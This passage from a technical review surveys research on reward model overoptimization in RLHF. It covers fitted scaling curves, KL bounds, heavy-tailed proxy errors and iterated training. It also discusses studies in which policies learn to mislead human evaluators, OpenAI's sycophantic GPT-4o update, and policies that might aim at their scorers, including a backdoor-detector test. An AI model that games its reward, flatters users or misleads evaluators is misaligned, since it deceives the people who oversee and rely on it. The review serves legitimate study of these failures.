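| Proxy size | Labels | R² with best-of-n | R² with reweighting |
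|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 97% to 99%, which holds only for the clean labels.

The data rule out faster growth. For the smallest proxy with clean labels under best-of-n, a reward proportional to M gave an R² of 0.571, and one proportional to √M gave 0.803. Growth with log M gave 0.990, which a statistical test could not distinguish from the 0.992 for √(log M). The test did favor √(log M) for the two larger proxies with clean labels. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M).

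The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they are nearly the same over this range. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and the square root of log M rises from 2.53 to 3.55. If the two formulas match at both ends, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise.

Either way, returns diminish quickly. Under the √(log M) formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to about 10,000 gives half the improvement of increasing it from 600 to 300,000. Gaining the same full improvement again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

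The design limits how a developer could use this result. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the proxy trained on 600 comparisons saw only two prompts. A developer who collects one comparison per prompt might see a different trend. That 600-comparison proxy also received only one training update, because each update used 600 comparisons. Gao and colleagues had worried about the same problem and checked for it by repeating the data, but Aouad and colleagues report no such check. The proxies also started from the same model and saw the prompts in the same order, so the ten points behind each fit are not independent.

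All the optimization was also fairly light. Best-of-8,192 amounts to 8 nats, and reweighting 8,192 responses cannot exceed log 8,192, or 9 nats. The researchers did not train policies or use human judges, and they list both as future work.

### Why the gold reward can rise only so fast

Aouad and colleagues' limit on the gold reward per unit of d is of the kind Bai and colleagues had guessed at. It has a short proof for a simplified case in which the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the initial policy chooses among responses without regard to their reward.

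Write R for the gold reward of a response, Δ for the average gain of the new policy over the initial one, and K for the KL divergence between them. The proof rests on a standard inequality that holds for any function f:

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log( average of e^f under the initial policy ).

Let f be t·(R − μ), where t is any positive number. The left side is then t·Δ. For a normal distribution, the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2), and taking its logarithm gives

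t·Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and therefore Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, so the best limit comes from the t that makes the right side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is

Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

With a σ of 1 and a KL divergence of 8 nats, t is 4 and the limit is 8/4 + 4/2 = 4. No policy at that distance, even one trained against a perfect reward model, can beat the initial policy by more than four standard deviations on average. Since d = √K, the limit grows linearly with d.

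A second argument brings in the comparisons. In the simplified case, the rewards of different responses are independent, so a response that appears in no comparison has an expected reward of μ. M comparisons contain at most 2M responses, of which some fraction p are suitable answers to any one prompt. The most a policy can do is pick the best of those, and the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws is at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). Combining the two limits gives

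Δ ≤ σ√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

This limit rises with the KL divergence and then stays flat. It explains why the gold reward can rise no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, but neither it nor the rest of the theory explains why the gold reward then falls. Overoptimization requires a proxy that is wrong in some systematic way, and the theory doesn't include one. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that scores each response at its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. Any policy's average proxy reward then equals its average gold reward, so raising one can't lower the other.

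They recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. This would allow about 2.3 more nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons. The starting point depends on p, which nobody has measured. With 300,000 comparisons, the formula gives 12.6 nats if p is 1 and 8 nats if p is 0.01.

The agreement between theory and experiment is also less direct than it looks. The theoretical policy improves by recognizing good responses that were in the comparison data, but every test prompt in the experiment was new, so the proxies must have learned general features of good answers. The gold scores weren't quite normally distributed either, and were skewed towards low values for all four prompts the researchers examined.

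### Heavy tails and the limits of a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty raised the gold reward no more than early stopping did. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined whether staying close to the initial policy can guarantee a good result. They proved that this depends on how quickly errors in the proxy become rarer as they get larger.

They treat the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

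Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², and a policy copies the initial one except that 1% of the time it writes a response with an error above 1,000. This raises its average proxy reward by roughly 10 points or more. The initial policy writes such responses once in a million times, so the new policy makes them 10,000 times as likely, but because they are only 1% of its output, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. A policy that instead writes a response with an error above a million once in 100,000 times gains at least as much reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. With a light tail, where the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the first of these policies would have a KL divergence of nearly 10 nats.

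If the error is heavy-tailed and the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy can therefore reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while its gold reward barely changes. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. PPO learns from responses it samples, and it would rarely sample a one-in-a-million response.

The opposite happens when the error and the gold reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the gold reward has no upper limit. The optimal policy's gold reward then grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero. This resembles the 2022 argument about independent, normally distributed noise.

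Neither result produces a curve that rises and then falls, but another of their theorems comes closer. It concerns keeping only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward of the remaining responses eventually returns to its original level.

Suppose, for example, that half of all responses have a gold reward of 1 and the other half have a gold reward of 0. The proxy reward equals the gold reward for 99% of responses and is 10 points too high for the remaining 1%, regardless of their quality. Keeping only responses with a proxy reward of at least 1 raises the average gold reward from 0.5 to 0.99, because it removes nearly all the bad ones. Keeping only those with a proxy reward of at least 5 leaves just the overrated 1%, half of which are good, so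 the average falls back to 0.5.

An independent error can bring the gold reward back to its starting level in this way, but not below it. The gold reward falls further only if the policy exploits errors that correlate with poor responses, such as a bonus for excessive length. Kwa and colleagues themselves think that errors are not independent in practice.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens were also roughly normal, but Starling's were harder to classify. They then searched for strings that Starling overrated. A Llama policy that wrote the best one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average reward would rise by only a few hundredths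 of a point.

These reward models therefore don't seem to have the flaw that the main theorem describes. However, the experiments measured the proxy's scores rather than its errors, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Heavy-tailed errors could be a danger for future rewards, such as trading profits, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused the 2022 curves.

### Alternatives to the KL penalty

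Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan showed that a KL penalty on an agent's individual actions can be ineffective, and suggested instead restraining how often the agent ends up in each situation. Kwa and colleagues add that their own theorem still applies if developers measure this restraint by KL divergence.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, changed the reward model instead. After ordinary training, they fine-tuned it to give the responses that best-of-n would select with it low scores relative to a reference policy's responses, while still predicting the human choices in its training data. This should remove the advantage of any response that scores highly without support from those choices.

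On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of best-of-n against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then ran PPO against the same reward model with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting point but still performed about as well as or better than several alternatives, including DPO and χPO, a method Huang and colleagues had based on a different divergence.

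This result supports the view that KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not whether the move made it worse. The same distance may ruin a policy trained against one reward model and be harmless with another. Xu and colleagues claim to prevent reward hacking, but their theoretical guarantee applies only to policies whose responses the comparison data covers well.

### Repeated rounds and the log k prediction

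Gao and colleagues had calculated that dividing training into k rounds with fresh labels should add β·d·log k to the gold reward, but they had not tested this. Two studies from 2025 come near this prediction.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained the reward model between stages without collecting any new labels. They reused the original comparisons but gave more weight to those between responses that the current policy was likely to write. The weight of a comparison is

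w = [ π(A|x) · π(B|x) ] / [ π_init(A|x) · π_init(B|x) ].

With enough data, this makes the old comparisons equivalent to a sample from the current policy. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, the method raised the average win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy writing Reddit summaries against the references from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 71.4% with two stages and 73.6% with three.

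The weights probably did not cause this improvement. Because they vary enormously, the researchers raised them to a small power (0.001 in the main experiments). If training has made both responses in a comparison e²⁰ times less likely, the full weight is e^(−40), but raising it to the power 0.001 gives about 0.96. Every comparison therefore counted for nearly as much as it would have without weights. A power of 0.01 gave the same win rate as 0.001, and 0.03 gave a slightly lower one.

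Ackermann and colleagues got much of the gain from a different change, which was to measure the KL penalty after each stage from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a single-seed test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, but did not reach the same gold score. Another reason retraining may have helped is that a new reward model can have different accidental errors from the old one, much like the members of an ensemble.

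The gains per stage do not follow log k closely. By that formula, a third stage should add about 58% as much as the second did. In the same single-seed test, the second stage added 1.06 points of gold score and the third added only 0.28. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the third stage added more than the second. The runs also differed in length, whereas the formula assumes a fixed total distance.

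Retraining the reward model more often made the results worse, although according to the formula it should help. Stages of 100,000 samples gave a higher gold score at a given KL divergence than stages of 25,000. The researchers suspected this was because PPO relies on a second network to predict reward, and that network had to start again after each change of reward model. The 2022 calculation leaves out any such effect of switching.

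Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested conditions closer to those in the prediction, because their gold model labeled new responses from the latest policy in each of four rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter policy and small proxy reward models, and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

Overoptimization shrank from round to round but had not disappeared after the fourth, with every option tested. For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds. This pattern is compatible with log k, which also flattens, but many other formulas would fit it equally well.

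Their comparison of training options is more informative about the prediction's assumptions. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. But each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, so later reward models had more data as well as fresher data, and the first round was below the 2022 threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Some of the improvement in later rounds may therefore have come from having more data.

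The 2022 calculation also assumes that each round starts from the previous round's final policy. Wolf and colleagues found that policies continued in this way often failed to recover from overoptimization in an earlier round. Restarting from the initial policy each time was more reliable, but then the distances covered in different rounds can't be added together, so the formula no longer applies. In both studies, each round had a fixed amount of training, so more rounds also meant more training in total. A direct test would hold the total distance constant, collect fresh labels in every round and vary only the number of rounds.

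### Held-out accuracy as a guide

Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, but later results have mostly gone against this. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The five had similar held-out losses, but only the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found no clear relation, among policies of the same size, between how accurately a policy predicted the labelers' choices and its win rate.

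In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov posed the most direct challenge in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which studied reward models that output verdicts in words instead of numerical scores. They trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of short stories. Some models named the better story immediately, while others generated reasoning first.

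At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that answered immediately. But when the judges were used to train policies, the gold model rated the policies from the immediate judges higher in seven of eight matched settings. With a judge and policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time. The policy trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961.

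The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the experiment doesn't establish that reasoning made the judges easier to exploit. A more limited follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive.

Held-out accuracy is still somewhat useful. Training the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its agreement with the gold model from 60.0% to 83.2%, and policies trained with it then reached a higher peak. The 2022 comparison also covered reward models with very different amounts of data and parameters. A large difference in accuracy may therefore predict which of two similar reward models will withstand more optimization, but a small difference, or one between models trained by different methods, may not.

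### Larger policies and larger judges

The finding that larger reward models withstand more optimization has held up in newer settings. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy reward models produced better final policies, and an ensemble outperformed a single proxy at every size. Raychev and colleagues found that, among judges that answered without reasoning first, larger ones kept improving a 4-billion-parameter policy even when the judge was larger than the policy. The trend was less regular for judges that reasoned first.

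There is much less new evidence on policy size. In the direct alignment experiments, the 1-billion-parameter policy moved further from its starting point than the larger ones at the same settings and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy's performance declined less, and hardly at all with one of the three methods. This contradicts the fear that a more capable policy exploits a reward model sooner. But these policies were also their own reward models, so the larger ones may have declined less because they were more accurate reward models.

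Raychev and colleagues kept the two roles separate and used policies from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a wider range than the fivefold range used in 2022. Their main conclusions concern the judge's size, not the policy's. Wolf and colleagues ran all their rounds with a single small policy and cited the 2022 result on policy size as one reason, although that result rested on only two sizes.

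## Whether a reward model can stand in for people

A gold reward model experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the model that labeled the proxy's training data. The result applies to people only if the gold model scores heavily optimized text roughly as people would. Gao and colleagues did not check this, but they listed "validating the synthetic setting" as future work and warned that it might not transfer to real use because of "substantial correlation between RMs" (reward models).

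The available human evidence, from Stiennon's labelers, supported the shape of the curves but not the numbers. The WebGPT results look similar and add a second task, but the paper doesn't indicate whether people or a model judged the answers.

### Errors that the gold model and the proxy share

The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models with a new final layer. If a proxy overrates a response, the gold model may therefore overrate it too, much as the two reward models in Bai's split-data test could share mistakes.

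Suppose people would rate a policy's gain at 1.0 midway through training and 0.6 by the end. If the gold model overrates the responses by 0.1 midway and by 0.6 at the end, because it shares the proxy's bias toward them, the gold scores are 1.1 and 1.2. The gold score therefore keeps rising after people would have wanted training to stop.

If the shared errors are smaller, the gold curve still turns down, but later and less steeply than a human-judged curve would. The gold model's own errors can create the opposite bias, for example if it gives a low score to an unusual style that people would have liked. Without human judgments of the optimized responses, the net effect is unknown, but the correlation Gao and colleagues worried about would make real overoptimization worse than their curves suggest.

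The proxies also had an easier task than a reward model trained on human preferences. A GPT-3 model can probably learn another GPT-3 model's preferences more easily than a person's, and the gold model never contradicted itself. Coste and colleagues explain that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and that researchers generally imitate this difficulty by making the gold model much larger than the proxy. The extra size may give the gold model finer preferences, but it doesn't remove blind spots that both models picked up from similar training text.

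High accuracy on held-out human comparisons is some evidence that a gold model can stand in for people. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reached 75.2%, about the rate at which Stiennon's researchers agreed with one another. But held-out accuracy is no more reliable for predicting how well a gold model judges heavily optimized text than it is for a proxy.

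### Crowdworkers beside simulated judges

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran the same experiment with crowdworkers and with simulated judges. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 demonstrations, then had 16 crowdworkers compare pairs of its responses to another 10,000 instructions. Two simulated judges also compared responses to these instructions. One was a single GPT-4 prompt with no randomness in its answers. The other was a pool of 13 annotators built from three OpenAI models, with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency.

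For each source of labels, the researchers trained a reward model and optimized against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a policy on the responses that best-of-n selects. The same source then judged the results against responses from an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. (The pool judged without the random flips.)

As the proxy reward increased, win rates judged by the crowdworkers rose and then fell. The noisy pool produced the same pattern. The single GPT-4 judge produced no decline and, unlike the crowdworkers, rated best-of-1,024 far above PPO.

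GPT-4 gave this misleading picture even though it agreed with the majority of crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did, 65% of the time against 66%. Dubois and colleagues suspected that it was too consistent. A single crowdworker's choice differed from the majority of three crowdworkers about 35% of the time, while a single GPT-4 choice differed from GPT-4's own majority 10% of the time, so a reward model could learn GPT-4's preferences from much cleaner labels. The labels in the 2022 experiment were cleaner still. Its curves still fell, but probably later than they would have with the same number of human labels.

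The noisy pool's success is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels because this was the lowest rate they tried that produced overoptimization, so they had partly built the decline into the simulation.

They also had crowdworkers judge policies trained on simulated labels, which tests the stand-in more directly. When the pool of simulated judges did the scoring, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% for the starting model to 46.8% for the best policy trained on the pool's labels. Crowdworkers gave the same two models 44% and 43%, so they saw no improvement. Noise in the training labels can explain a poor policy, but it can't explain why the pool, judging without that noise, found a gain that people did not. An error shared by the pool and the reward model trained on its labels would explain the difference.

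The simulation was much better at ranking methods. When the same source, either simulated or human, provided a method's training labels and judged the result, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98 across the systems tested, which included several existing models. A developer could therefore use simulated judges to choose between PPO and expert iteration, but would still need people to find out whether the resulting policy had improved.

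The human results also agree with the 2022 finding that reinforcement learning peaks higher than best-of-n. Crowdworkers preferred PPO's responses to Davinci003's 55.1% of the time and best-of-1,024's 50.7% of the time. However, the gap is a little under two standard errors, and the PPO runs included a KL penalty. The size of the decline in human preference is less clear, because the paper's tables give 51% for best-of-16, almost the same as for best-of-1,024.

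### The missing fit to human judgments

*AlpacaFarm* plots win rates against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, so its graphs can't be compared directly with the 2022 formulas. However, its costs suggest that collecting the data for such a comparison is now affordable. Crowdworkers judged one policy on all 805 test instructions for $242. At that price, a ten-point curve would cost about $2,400 and ten curves about $24,000, with a standard error of around 1.8 percentage points at each point. Unlike WebGPT's answers, these were short and took about a minute to compare, and finding the exact peak would take more judgments. Still, cost no longer fully explains the lack of human-judged curves.

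Researchers have mostly continued to use models in place of people. Besides cost, one reason given in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) is that people can't supply numerical scores quickly enough to follow a training run. The paper's more realistic test used GPT-4o instead of people to compare policies saved at two points in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used GPT-4.1 Nano and Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, as its gold judges.

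Later work on the formulas has the same limitation. *RePO* (2025) reports that a curve of the 2022 type describes its results accurately, but those results are win rates judged by GPT-4, as were those in the earlier study of direct alignment methods. *RePO* also replaces the square root of the KL divergence with the average margin by which the policy favors preferred responses over rejected ones. No one appears to have fitted either 2022 formula to human judgments yet.

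Researchers can also check a proxy against an answer key instead of a gold model. Cobbe and colleagues had done this when they found that accuracy peaked at 400 solutions per problem. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on legal questions. The results below come from three early checkpoints tested on 84 held-out questions.

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
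|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The fall from 42 correct answers to 28 is a little over two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. The evidence is much stronger over all of training. On a separate set of 320 questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Meanwhile, its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

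These results confirm that a proxy score can rise while correctness falls sharply, but they don't validate the 2022 curves. The checkpoints show only a decline, at KL divergences far below those where the curves peaked. The comparison also doesn't show whether a gold reward model's scores would have fallen with correctness or been raised by the citations.

### When people approve of wrong answers

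Even a curve judged entirely by people would measure their approval, which is different from what they want. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this second gap in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known answers, programming and reading comprehension on long passages. They compared the policy before and after PPO on whether its output was correct and whether human evaluators thought it was.

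For reading comprehension, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the passage and the policy's argument. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments. The researchers used two reward models for reading comprehension, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

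| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of its answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs after training, so they had not put in less effort.

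Wen and colleagues explain this by the same mechanism that makes correlated reward models a problem. A reward model learns from human judgments, so it inherits some human weaknesses, and a policy that exploits those weaknesses in the reward model will exploit them in people too. The programming reward, for example, correlated with the evaluators' judgments at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators correlated with one another (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

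The study compares only the start and end of training, so it doesn't show whether approval would eventually have peaked. Its set-up has also drawn serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. Under these conditions, the policy could learn to sound right without being able to learn which answers were correct. When they reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

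Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the proxy reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the proxy reward rose, so the missing text does not explain the whole difference. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

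Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, that such truncation is common in popular training software. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long documents either. This fairly describes some labeling work, but the original paper presents the result as a consequence of standard practice and doesn't mention either restriction. In the one setting that anyone has rerun, training with the full text made the policy more accurate.

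The human measurements still establish that approval can diverge from correctness, at least when the reward can't detect factual errors. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The critics accept the general risk and say the problem has already occurred in released products trained on user feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

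The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings had probably amplified the problem because they can favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

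None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the trial users' approval over its expert testers' doubts. If it had plotted an overoptimization curve using those users' preferences as the gold standard, it might have seen steady improvement.

The episode shows that this kind of failure can get through a large developer's review and reach the public. It doesn't show which change caused the failure, because OpenAI reported no comparison run that removed only the ratings. OpenAI also didn't publish results from different points in training. Lighter optimization against the same signals might have produced a better model, which would make this a case of overoptimization. Or the mix of signals might have rewarded flattery from the first step, in which case stopping earlier wouldn't have fixed the problem.

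### Policies that aim at the scorer

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that stronger models might do so, and that the fitted trends might then stop holding, perhaps abruptly.

The formulas assume that a policy encounters the proxy's errors gradually as it moves away from its starting point, which is why the early part of a curve can predict the rest. A policy that could detect when its scorer was likely to make errors could exploit them without moving far. As in Kwa's heavy-tail example, drastically changing 1% of its responses could add less than 0.1 nats of KL divergence, in the region where the 2022 curves show only improvement. The average gold reward might hardly change, even if those responses did most of the harm. A policy that had learned what evaluators look for would probably also get undeserved high scores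 from a gold model trained on their judgments.

You can't tell from scores alone whether a policy is doing this. In the study by Wen and colleagues, some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the policy had never seen those tests. The researchers suggested that the policy may have learned to predict the tests. But training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, so the policy could have become good at that without representing the people who wrote them.

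They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a hidden cue, but on the policy trained with RLHF it did little better than guessing. The detector may have failed, or there may have been no deliberate deception for it to find.

The 2022 judgment that models were too weak to manipulate their scorers applied to policies of at most 6 billion parameters, and today's leading systems are far more capable. Most repeat experiments since 2023 have used policies of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about whether the curves would hold for a policy that reasons about how it is scored.
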